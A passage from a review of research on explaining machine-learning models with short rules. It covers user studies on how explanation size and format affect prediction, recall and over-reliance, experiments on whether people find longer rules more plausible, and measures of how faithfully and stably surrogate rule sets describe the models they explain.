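People took longer when there were more concepts, but they spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. This may be why they overlooked more concepts when there were 32. Yet the predictions did not get worse. For the concept-based explanations, each prediction was the class that scored highest given the concepts a person had marked, and perfect recognition would have made every prediction correct. Perhaps the additional concepts made up for the ones people missed, much as several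 cues in tallying can make up for a mistake on one.

The experiment supports keeping the number of concepts low to save time and improve recognition. It gives less support to a specific limit of 32, because predictions were about equally accurate at every size. The computer also did all the arithmetic, so the experiment didn't test a difficulty that readers of a real explanation would face.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

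All these participants could look at the explanation while they answered. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also tested people when they couldn't see it. Their 340 participants completed more than 27,000 trials on either wine quality or mushroom edibility. A small neural network made the predictions from at most six features, and a surrogate explained them. Some participants saw the surrogate as a decision tree, and others saw it as a list of weights to multiply by the features and add up. A third group sometimes saw one and sometimes the other.

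Participants first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, with feedback after each one. They then had 40 cases in which they tried to reverse its output by changing one feature. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to manage without it in others. These are the results for the prediction task, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Subject and explanation | Explanation in view | Explanation hidden |
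|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Wine, tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | No significant difference | 72.3% |

People who had learned from a tree did much worse when they could no longer see it, while people who had learned from weights did about equally well with or without them. Someone using weights can remember roughly that alcohol counts in favour of a wine and vinegar against it, but someone following a tree has to remember exact thresholds and their order. This matters for explanations that people must apply from memory, and it is evidence against the assumption that a short rule is always easiest to remember.

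Which format worked better also depended on the subject. Trees led to more accurate predictions about mushrooms when the explanation was in view, and weights led to more accurate predictions about wine when it was hidden. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is because the features of wine affect its quality in a roughly additive way, while those of mushrooms interact more. A tree can show that a wide cap is a bad sign only on a short mushroom, but a single weight for width cannot. The mushroom trees were also slightly smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interactions.

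Half of the participants saw a simpler explanation and half a more complex one. The simpler trees had at most two questions on any path, and the more complex ones had at most three. The simpler lists had three weights, and the more complex ones had six. This difference had no significant effect on accuracy, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues dropped it from the rest of their analysis. But each combination of subject, format and size had fewer than 30 participants on average, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The range of sizes was also narrow, since a tree with three questions per path has at most eight rules, compared with the 32 that Ramon and colleagues allow.

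Even such small trees did not ensure correct answers. The trees agreed with the network in 90% of the cases participants saw, so someone who followed the tree exactly would have scored 90%. Scores with a tree in view were 11 to 15 points below that. Some people probably misread the tree, and others may have stopped trusting it after the feedback showed it was sometimes wrong.

People did even worse when they had to reverse the network's output. With wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of cases after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from trees. One reason is that moving a feature past a threshold in the tree changes the tree's prediction but may not change the network's.

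### How do readers choose a strategy?

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the reader, called CoXAM. They began by asking 24 students to think aloud as they used the explanations. The students used three strategies to make predictions. Some followed the tree from question to question. Some multiplied the largest weights by the features and roughly added the results. Others ignored the exact weights and judged from an impression of which features mattered and in which direction.

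CoXAM assumes that readers choose the strategy with the highest value, where

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × time

and γ is what a second is worth to the reader. For wine, with the explanation in view, CoXAM's simulated readers were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds when they judged by impression. When they followed the tree, they were right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. If a second is worth one percentage point, judging by impression has the higher value, at 75.5 − 11.2 = 64.3 compared with 72.1 − 8.7 = 63.4. If a second is worth two points, following the tree wins by 54.7 to 53.1. CoXAM accordingly predicts that people who have seen both kinds of explanation will often choose the tree for wine, even though it is slightly less accurate, because it is faster.

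The probability and the time depend partly on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the features of a wine contribute +5, +1 and +2 to its score. These all have the same sign, so the evidence has its maximum strength of 1. If they contribute +5, −1 and −2, the total is 2 out of a possible 8, and the strength falls to 0.25. With weaker evidence, CoXAM takes longer and makes more mistakes. It also adds a second for each item read and two seconds for each explicit calculation.

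When the explanation is hidden, CoXAM has to retrieve its parts from memory. Ignoring random variation, the strength of a memory is

ln(1/√*t*<sub>1</sub> + 1/√*t*<sub>2</sub> + …)

where each *t* is the number of seconds since the reader last used that item, the time before that, and so on. An item used once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of ln 0.1, or −2.3. If the reader also used it 25 seconds ago, the strength rises to ln(0.1 + 0.2), or −1.2. Memories below a certain strength are lost. To follow a tree, the reader needs a feature, a threshold and the next question at each step, and uses the lower questions only in the cases that reach them. That gives a plausible reason why people remembered trees badly.

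CoXAM's simulated accuracy on predictions was close to that of the participants, with a correlation of 0.91 across twelve combinations of subject, explanation and visibility. However, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had first adjusted the model to each participant's answers, so the correlation shows that it fits those answers, not that it could have forecast them. The model is also poorly suited to finding when a tree becomes too deep, because it adds up how far each feature lies from its threshold, so every further question increases the evidence. In the model, a longer path therefore takes more time to read but does not make a mistake more likely, unless the reader has to recall it.

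### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. They saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

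In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw all eight guessed worst, worse even than people who saw none. The second experiment repeated the test with prices typical of the whole United States and got the same result. This is the clearest evidence that a smaller explanation can help people predict a model. However, both experiments tested weights, which require arithmetic that rules do not.

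Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Their own estimates were less accurate than the model's on ordinary apartments, so following it more closely would have improved them. But people who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights.

The third experiment used another measure, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's prediction that the person moves after seeing it. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between those two presentations either.

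Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it overestimated the price. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not, even though the bathroom weight could have alerted them to the problem. The number of features had no strong effect, so even a model with just two weights did not help people catch the mistake.

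There were two likely explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Alternatively, people who saw the weights may have correctly predicted the model's high price, written it down, and then been reluctant to move far from their own number. The fourth experiment didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights still corrected the mistake less, so this reluctance cannot be the whole explanation.

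Two changes to the procedure removed the disadvantage without shortening the explanation. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who later saw its weights did no worse on the unusual apartment than the rest. In the fourth, showing the weights made no significant difference for people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank that wants its staff to catch a model's mistakes might therefore do better to flag unusual applicants than to shorten the explanation.

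The format of an explanation may also affect how well people catch mistakes. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. A digital assistant recommended a direction at each junction, but about 30% of its advice was wrong. Its explanations for wrong advice mentioned an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, and participants had learned to look for this. They made fewer mistakes when the explanation was a sentence than when it was a decision tree or a highlighted picture. A sentence is usually shorter than a tree, but the formats differ in so many other ways that the result is only weak evidence about the effect of length.

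### When a short explanation leaves too much out

Shortening an explanation can also leave out something readers need. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways to simplify. An explanation is less sound if it describes the system inaccurately, for example by replacing a complicated model with a few rules. It is less complete if it leaves out parts of the system. In the study, seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to songs from a music recommender and tried to explain why it had chosen each one.

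The recommender first found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs with a collection of 100 decision trees. Kulesza and colleagues divided the participants into four groups:

| Explanation of the song choice | How much of the rest of the system the explanation covered | Understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the actual trees | Most | Three of the four highest scores |
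| A surrogate tree with one feature | Most | Second-highest average |
| A larger surrogate tree | A moderate amount | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| A sample of the actual trees | Least | Among the lowest scores |

The fullest explanation worked best, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the moderate one to strike the best balance between detail and simplicity. The group with the one-feature tree also did fairly well, which suggests that people given a very short rule can still understand a system if they also learn how the rest of it works. A diagram of the whole process was one of the most useful additions. Half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation.

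However, people who saw the actual trees asked questions and expressed uncertainty more often, an average of 7.0 times each compared with 3.3 for the others. They also looked at the diagram of the whole process about half as often as the group with the one-feature tree. A complicated part of an explanation can therefore draw attention away from a more useful part.

Each group had only four or five people, so chance could account for much of the difference between them. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, because it subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones, and people who receive more information have more to say. Even so, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. A reader of two short rules might likewise wonder whether the bank also considers an applicant's age, and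 could not find out from the rules.

### Which sizes have researchers tested?

The effect of size depends on what readers have to do, and on how large the larger explanation was.

| Experiment | Sizes compared | Effect of the larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | 2 to 10 lines | 8 to 9 seconds slower; accuracy about the same |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Trees with 2 or 3 questions per path; 3 or 6 weights | No significant effect on accuracy |
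| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 weights | Worse at predicting the model; no strong effect on catching its mistakes |
| *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* | 8 to 32 concepts | 29 seconds slower; worse at recognising concepts; predictions about the same |

The best-supported reason to prefer smaller explanations is that people can use them faster. Saving ten seconds per case makes a substantial difference to a clerk who checks hundreds of cases a day, but hardly matters to an applicant who reads one explanation of one refusal. The evidence that smaller explanations also make people more accurate is weaker, at least when people can see the explanation and take their time. It comes mainly from the comparison of two weights with eight. In Abdul and colleagues' experiment on house prices, by contrast, people answered "what if" questions best with the most complicated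 charts.

Format affected recall more than size did within the small range of sizes that Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested. But Abdul and colleagues found that people redrew simpler charts better from memory, so size might well affect recall across a wider range of rule sets. There is no good evidence that smaller explanations help people catch mistakes.

None of these experiments tested a rule set as large as Ramon and colleagues allow, which is 32 rules of five conditions each. If each extra rule added one second, 32 rules would take about 22 seconds longer than ten. But people may not read to the end of such a list, and the estimate comes from volunteers who had passed a test on much shorter lists. The limit of five conditions has even less support. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' deeper trees had more conditions per rule, but they also had more rules, and Lage and colleagues lengthened only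 the outputs. To find out whether a sixth condition makes a rule harder to use, researchers would have to vary the number of conditions while keeping the number of rules, the outputs and the layout the same.

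## Do people find shorter rules more convincing?

People can apply a rule correctly and still not believe it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate two qualities that people often confuse when they call a model "interpretable". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that approves every loan is perfectly comprehensible, since nobody could misapply it, but few people would accept it as an account of how a bank should choose borrowers.

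In 2000, the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that there was "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". Some later studies found that they do, but others did not. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. When the models concerned labour contracts, which the students probably knew something about, they rated the larger models as more understandable. When the models prescribed contact lenses, they favoured the smaller ones. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help readers who know the subject and confuse those who don't. That is a reasonable guess, but the two data sets differ in many ways besides familiarity.

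Doctors in a study by Kononenko (1993) rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes model, which listed every attribute with its weight, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

### Pairs of long and short rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people a longer and a shorter rule that made the same kind of prediction and asked which seemed more plausible. The rules predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how many traffic accidents a country had, how good life was in a city, or whether critics liked a film. Most people can follow a rule on these subjects but can't easily tell whether it is true.

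A fair test compares rules that differ in length but fit the data about equally well. Some pairs came from a standard program that lists rules with up to five conditions. For others, a program built two rules to cover the same example. It built one by excluding counterexamples as fast as possible, which tends to make rules short, and the other by keeping as many correct cases as possible, which tends to make them long. For mushrooms, the first method produced "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", which was right for all 2,160 mushrooms it matched. The second produced a rule with five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring), which was right for all 2,192 it matched. The longer rule is no narrower because it uses different conditions instead of adding to the one about odour.

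The experiments had 390 participants in total, all online workers in the United States, Britain or Canada. They compared two rules on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, which is positive if people favoured longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment, which also tested whether people understood "and".

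| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements in the first experiment | Correlation | Correlation with the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not significantly prefer the shorter rules on any subject, and on two subjects they preferred the longer ones. But the strongest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, each judged by 25 people. The analysis treats all 250 judgements as separate data points, so a few unusual pairs could account for much of the correlation. The experiment is better evidence against a general preference for short rules than for a preference for long ones.

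### How can an extra condition make a rule seem more probable?

Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that might affect how people read rules. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. In their 1983 report, 85% of people chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge how probable something is by how well it fits their picture of a typical case (the representativeness heuristic), and Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

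People can also go wrong by misreading "and" or by averaging. Suppose that, of a bank's 1,000 past borrowers, 400 rented their homes, 500 had no savings, and 200 fitted both descriptions. A rule for borrowers who "rent and have no savings" matches those 200. But "and" sometimes joins two groups, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", and someone who reads it this way will think that the rule covers 700 people (400 + 500 − 200). Someone who averages the two shares, 40% and 50%, will expect it to cover 450. Now add a third condition that 900 of the 1,000 borrowers met, such as having lived in the country for over a year:

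| How the reader combines the conditions | Borrowers covered, two conditions | Borrowers covered, three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 200 | At most 200 |
| Reading "and" as "or" | 700 | At least 900 |
| Averaging the shares | 450 | 600 |

The extra condition can only narrow the rule, but on either mistaken reading it seems to widen it.

Both mistakes are common in problems like Linda's. In experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, participants shaded a diagram to show what they thought "and" meant, and about a quarter treated it as joining two groups. Edmund Fantino and colleagues found that a simple average of the separate probabilities accounted for about 49% of the variation in people's judgements of a conjunction.

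But preferring a longer rule is not necessarily a fallacy. The table shows how many borrowers meet a rule's conditions, whereas a reader may care more about how often the rule's prediction is right for those borrowers. Adding conditions can't increase the number of borrowers a rule covers, but it can increase the share it predicts correctly. If 60 of the 400 renters defaulted, a rule that predicts default for all renters is right 15% of the time. If 50 of the 200 renters without savings defaulted, the longer rule is right 25% of the time.

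A reader may also want a rule to describe something rather than identify it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but a list that also mentions size, grey skin, tusks and big ears describes them much better. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that people may prefer longer rules partly because they confuse these two purposes.

Some of the biases in the review favour short rules. In one forensic study, people who heard weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty. By analogy, adding a weak condition to a rule could make it less believable. Information bias, a tendency to want more information even if it can't affect the decision, favours longer rules. For example, people judged a medical test worth doing although no result would change the treatment. The review doesn't show which tendency is stronger when people read rules, because almost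 all of its evidence comes from other tasks.

### Which causes did the experiments support?

Fürnkranz and colleagues checked several of these explanations. To test whether people misread "and", they added screening questions in which one of the two rules contained conditions that could not both be true. Anyone who understood "and" should have preferred the other rule. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, and the preference for longer rules about mushrooms weakened but remained significant. Misreading "and" therefore plausibly explains part of the preference for longer rules. But the new questions also raised the share of people who failed the screening from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have been more careful in other ways too.

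Other participants rated how relevant each feature or condition was to the prediction. On every subject but traffic accidents, a rule seemed more plausible if it contained a condition rated highly relevant. With mushrooms, plausibility rose with the relevance of a rule's most relevant feature (a correlation of 0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of its features (−0.11). One highly relevant condition can apparently make up for several less relevant ones, and a longer rule has more chances to include such a condition.

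An earlier study of rules about cities fits this finding. People found it plausible that life is good in a city that has hosted the Summer Olympics, a rule with one condition. They were unconvinced by a rule with two conditions, the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there. The shorter rule was more convincing here, probably because of its content.

The experiments didn't clearly support recognition, the idea that people trust a rule if they have heard of the things it mentions. Fürnkranz and colleagues used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, and found no significant relation to plausibility. This test was indirect, since a topic with many links may still be unfamiliar to a particular reader. The researchers didn't test representativeness separately.

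Another experiment told people how well each rule had performed. One pair concerned films with bad ratings:

- If the film is in English, its rating is bad: right for 518 of 995 films (52%).
- If the film is in English and came out in 2010, its rating is bad: right for 29 of 55 films (53%).

The second rule's extra percentage point means almost nothing, because sampling error alone gives its success rate a margin of about 13 points either way, compared with about three for the first rule. Across all the pairs about films, people preferred rules with higher success rates (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases supporting a rule had no significant effect. Extra conditions often raise a rule's success rate in the sample while leaving fewer cases to support it. Readers who see these figures may therefore favour long rules that overfit the data, so asking people to choose the most convincing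 rules is a poor safeguard against overfitting.

### One cause or two?

In research on everyday explanations, by contrast, people seem to prefer simpler ones. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one of them. 96% of the students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

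This could simply be good reasoning about probability. If each disease affects 5% of aliens independently, only 0.25% have any particular pair, so a single disease is twenty times as likely. Of the students who chose the single disease, 39% said it was more probable. Another 39% said one disease was enough to explain the symptoms, and 17% appealed to simplicity itself.

In later experiments, Lombrozo told people how common the diseases were. They still favoured the single disease until the pair was about four times as probable. For example, if 50 of 750 aliens have the single disease, and the other two diseases are equally common and independent, the pair becomes as probable as the single disease once each of its diseases affects about 194 aliens (194² / 750 ≈ 50). For the pair to be four times as probable, each must affect about 387 aliens, more than half the population.

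People who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. But they no longer preferred the simple explanation when the information clearly showed that the complex one was more probable. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they lack clearer information.

Simplicity does not always win, even in medical puzzles like these. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations are generally more probable before one looks at the data, but often account for the data less well. Both considerations matter, because

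probability of an explanation given the data ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the explanation is true

Suppose 5% of patients have a disease that produces the observed symptoms 10% of the time, and 1% have a pair of diseases that always produces them. The single disease then produces the symptoms in 0.5% of patients and the pair in 1%, so the pair is twice as probable an explanation.

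*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults that compared three causal structures. The preference for one cause was strongest when two causes would each have explained a separate effect, as with the alien. The preference was modest when two causes together explained a single effect. In the third structure, people preferred the more complex explanation.

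These findings are easier to reconcile with the experiments on rules if we distinguish causes from conditions. The alien's diseases are hidden, so each one in the diagnosis is another guess that could be wrong. The conditions in a rule are usually facts that the reader can check. If a bank refuses someone a loan because they rent and have no savings, the applicant already knows both facts. Adding the second fact doesn't make the explanation less probable in the way that adding a second disease does, although it does add the claim that the bank considered savings. A preference for fewer causes is therefore weak evidence that people want fewer conditions.

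### A short explanation of a schedule

People clearly preferred shorter explanations in a study of meeting schedules. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, asked people to imagine that a computer had scheduled two meetings for them and three colleagues. Each person had rated the possible times from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and the ratings for the chosen schedule totalled 10. The explanations showed why an earlier schedule would have been worse. The shortest used only two ratings for the earlier time, the reader's 4 and a colleague's 7, which already add up to 11. Longer versions added up three or four ratings to reach 11.

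| Comparison | People | Found the shorter version easier to understand | Would give the shorter version to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ratings or 3 | 64 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 ratings or 4 | 63 | 81% | 78% |

A reader can add up the ratings, and once the total passes 10, the case against the earlier schedule is complete and further ratings cannot make it more certain. A reader told that a mushroom has a white veil and closely spaced gills has no such proof, so each further condition may look like more evidence. The studies also asked different questions. Rachmut and colleagues asked which explanation was easier to understand and which one people would pass on, whereas the experiments on rules asked which was more plausible. Someone might well be more convinced by a long explanation even if a short one is easier to understand.

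The versions also differed in content. The shortest one included Bob's 7, the worst possible rating, while the longer ones replaced it with milder ratings. People may have liked the shortest explanation because Bob's strong objection is a good reason to reject a time. To isolate the effect of length, a study would have to keep Bob's rating in every version and add others to it.

### Being persuaded and understanding

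An explanation can persuade people because they have misunderstood it. Anyone who reads "and" as "or" will think a long rule covers more cases than it does, and may therefore trust it more. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that a person who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it, and that often the opposite may be true.

The amount of detail in an explanation can affect how much people rely on the advice that comes with it. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) observed eight clinicians diagnosing imaginary patients with balance disorders, helped by one of two versions of a computer system. A fuller explanation of the facts behind a diagnosis increased clinicians' trust, but it also led them to over-rely on the system and accept wrong suggestions. Those who saw less detail questioned the system more and relied too much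 on their own judgement, even when the system was right. Telling clinicians how confident the system was had only a slight effect. With eight people split between two versions, the study is early evidence at best.

Newer work supports the worry about over-reliance but provides less evidence about length. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) compared four types of explanation in a clinical support system. People found two types easier to understand, but explanations in general could still lead people to rely too heavily on the system's recommendations. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistake, but the number of weights made little difference.

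Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and doctors who see a brief explanation accept 70% of its diagnoses, whether right or wrong. They accept 56 correct diagnoses and 14 incorrect ones. If a longer explanation only makes the system more convincing, and doctors accept 90% of its diagnoses, they accept 72 correct ones and 18 incorrect ones. The doctors follow more good advice, but they are no better at telling it from bad. If the explanation had helped them understand when the system fails, they would have accepted more of the correct diagnoses and fewer of the incorrect ones.

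A survey of which explanation people find more convincing cannot show whether that explanation makes them less likely to notice errors. If a bank lengthened its explanations until its loan officers stopped objecting, it might only have made the officers less likely to notice when a loan was wrongly refused.

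## Does a short rule set describe the model it explains?

People can find an explanation clear and convincing even if it misstates what the model does. To check whether rules describe a model accurately, researchers usually measure fidelity, which is how often the rules and the model make the same prediction. Rules that predict real outcomes well can still disagree with the model, so measuring their accuracy on those outcomes can't replace this comparison.

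### How far can two accurate models disagree?

Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and a short rule set is right in a share *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If both are right in a share *x* of the cases, both are wrong in 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*, so

fidelity = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*x*

The share *x* cannot be larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. It also cannot be smaller than *a* + *b* − 1, or than zero if that number is negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives

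|*a* + *b* − 1| ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|

If the model is right 85% of the time and the rules 80%, the rules' fidelity to the model can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 65% if the two are never wrong on the same case, because the model's 15% of errors and the rules' 20% then all count as disagreements.

On the same Broward County defendants, short rule lists were 66.5% accurate and COMPAS was 66.0% accurate. With those accuracies, the lists and COMPAS could make the same prediction for as few as 32.5% of the defendants or as many as 99.5%. The lists may be a good replacement for COMPAS, but their accuracy is almost no evidence of how COMPAS works.

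What a heuristic leaves out can make it good for decisions but poor as an explanation of a model. Take-the-best predicts well partly because it ignores how cues overlap, but this also makes it a poor description of a regression that accounts for the overlap.

### Rules for models with thousands of features

Ramon and colleagues measured fidelity on nine data sets. The models were logistic regressions with thousands of features, and the rules came from decision trees with one to five levels of questions. Some trees used the original features, while others used groups of related features that a program had formed from the data.

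The table gives the fidelity on new cases, with a second measure, the F-score, in brackets. For comparison, the second column gives the approximate fidelity of a "rule" with no conditions, which always gives the model's more common answer. (It leaves out the ninth data set, from a dating site, because one of its reported results breaks the bound above, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

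| Data and prediction | Always the same answer | Rules with original features | Rules with grouped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films, small set: gender | 71% | 72.4% (82.0%) | 75.3% (84.1%) |
| MovieLens films, large set: gender | 72% | 75.5% (34.4%) | 78.9% (57.8%) |
| Tweets about airlines: positive or not | 84% | 90.5% (64.0%) | 90.8% (65.5%) |
| Facebook "likes": gender | 68% | 75.1% (41.4%) | 81.7% (68.0%) |
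| Yahoo films: gender | 71% | 77.3% (85.6%) | 80.4% (86.8%) |
| Supermarket purchases: age | 55% | 68.7% (58.3%) | 69.4% (62.2%) |
| News posts: about atheism or not | 96% | 96.4% (32.7%) | 96.1% (27.7%) |
| Flickr pictures: many comments or few | 63% | 63.2% (0.8%) | 83.7% (78.1%) |

On Flickr, the rules with original features had a fidelity of 63.2%, which might seem moderately good. But always answering "no" would have done about as well, and the rules did almost exactly that. The F-score exposes this because it depends only on the positive cases. It combines precision (of the pictures the rules call popular, the share that the model also calls popular) with recall (of the pictures the model calls popular, the share that the rules find):

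F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rules' F-score on Flickr was 0.84%. With perfect precision, that means they found only about 0.4% of the pictures that the model called popular. A reader would learn almost nothing from them about what makes a picture popular according to the model. The rules for news posts have a similar weakness. Their fidelity was 96%, but the model answers "no" 96% of the time, so a rule that always answered "no" would have the same fidelity.

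Grouping the features improved fidelity on seven of these eight data sets. The average gain over all eight was 4.6 percentage points, and more than half of it came from Flickr. Even with grouped features, the rules for supermarket purchases gave a different prediction from the model's for three out of ten customers.

Deeper trees generally had higher fidelity. On five of the eight data sets, the best tree with grouped features had five levels, the most that Ramon and colleagues allowed, so larger trees might have matched the model better. Depth made little difference on the news posts and the small set of films, and Ramon and colleagues suggest that an extremely simple explanation may do as well as a longer one in such cases. But even the best rules on these two data sets were not much better than giving the same answer every time, so the longer explanations captured little that a short one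 would miss.

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) offers the user several trees that trade fidelity against simplicity, rather than fixing one limit in advance. Suppose trees with three, five and six questions have fidelities of 80%, 88% and 86%. The third is pointless because the second is both simpler and more faithful, but the choice between the first two depends on the user. The paper's program searches quickly for good trees and then checks that no tree with a similar score is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The user can see how much fidelity a shorter tree loses, but still has to decide how much to give up.

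### Does the same model always get the same explanation?

Ramon and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the data would change the rules extracted for the same model. They drew ten random samples from the training data, extracted rules from each, and compared the features in every pair of explanations. They measured stability as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either explanation. If two explanations have five features each and share two, the stability is 2/8, or 25%.

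With the original features, stability ranged from 6% to 38% on the eight data sets, so two analysts could explain the same model with rules that share hardly any features. Grouping did not reliably raise stability. Stability reached 75% or more on two data sets where the program formed only ten groups, since there were few groups to choose from. On the tweets, with 700 groups, it fell from 33% to 18%.

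An unstable explanation can still be faithful, because several rule sets can match a model equally well, just as several models can predict equally well. But a reader who sees only one rule set may mistake its features for the ones that affect the model's predictions.

### Where does the complexity go?

Grouping shortens the rules partly by making each condition more complicated. The program assigns every original feature to one group. A person's value for a group is the share of their activity in that group, so someone who has liked 170 pages, 17 of them in the group, has a value of 0.1. "More than 0.05 in this group" counts as one condition, however many pages the group contains.

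On Flickr, the program sorted 190,991 features into 30 groups, an average of more than 6,000 per group. A reader usually interprets a group from its most heavily weighted features, perhaps the top 20, and has to assume that the thousands of others are similar. The number of conditions stays within the limit because each group counts as one condition, however many features it contains.

Groups that people already understand would solve this problem, but rules that used them described the models less well. Ramon and colleagues had expert categories for two of the data sets. On Facebook, rules with 50 such categories had a fidelity of 77.7%, compared with 81.7% for the program's groups. On the large set of films, rules with 18 categories reached 71.5%, which was lower than the rules with single films and no better than always answering "no".

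### From a 42-feature equation to a seven-feature rule

A model can also be too long to read even though nothing in it is hidden. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a model of this kind and shorten it step by step. It predicts loan defaults and fraud by multiplying the features, each raised to its own power:

score = *α* × *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × *x*<sub>m</sub><sup>β<sub>m</sub></sup>

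If *α* is positive, a feature with a positive power raises the predicted risk and one with a negative power lowers it. For one set of loans, the equation had 42 features. Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified it in these ways:

1. Prune the equation by dropping the features with the smallest powers, as long as its performance on a separate part of the data stays within 0.01 of the original.
2. Make a directional rule by replacing each remaining power with +1 or −1.
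3. Make a scorecard from the pruned equation by turning each feature into a yes-or-no condition, split at the median, that is worth one to five points.
4. Make a tally by giving each of those conditions one point.

The example shown to readers has seven features after pruning. The directional rule predicts default when the interest received is high, the total payment is low, the last payment was small and long ago, the borrower's income is high, and the loan is recent and has little principal left.

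The rule behind this sentence is compensatory, meaning one feature can offset another, although the sentence reads like a list of seven conditions that must all hold. With only the first two features, the score would be interest divided by payment. A borrower with interest of 8 and a payment of 4 scores 2, while a borrower with interest of 2 and a payment of 0.5 scores 4. The second borrower counts as riskier despite much lower interest, because the payment is lower by an even larger factor. A reader who took the sentence literally would require every condition to hold, and would also have to guess what "high" means.

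The scorecard and tally are more exact. The scorecard gives five points each for high interest and low total payment, two each for the next two conditions and one each for the other three. It flags anyone with at least 11 of the 17 points. The tally flags anyone who meets at least six of the seven conditions. Writing the tally as if-then rules would take seven rules with six conditions each.

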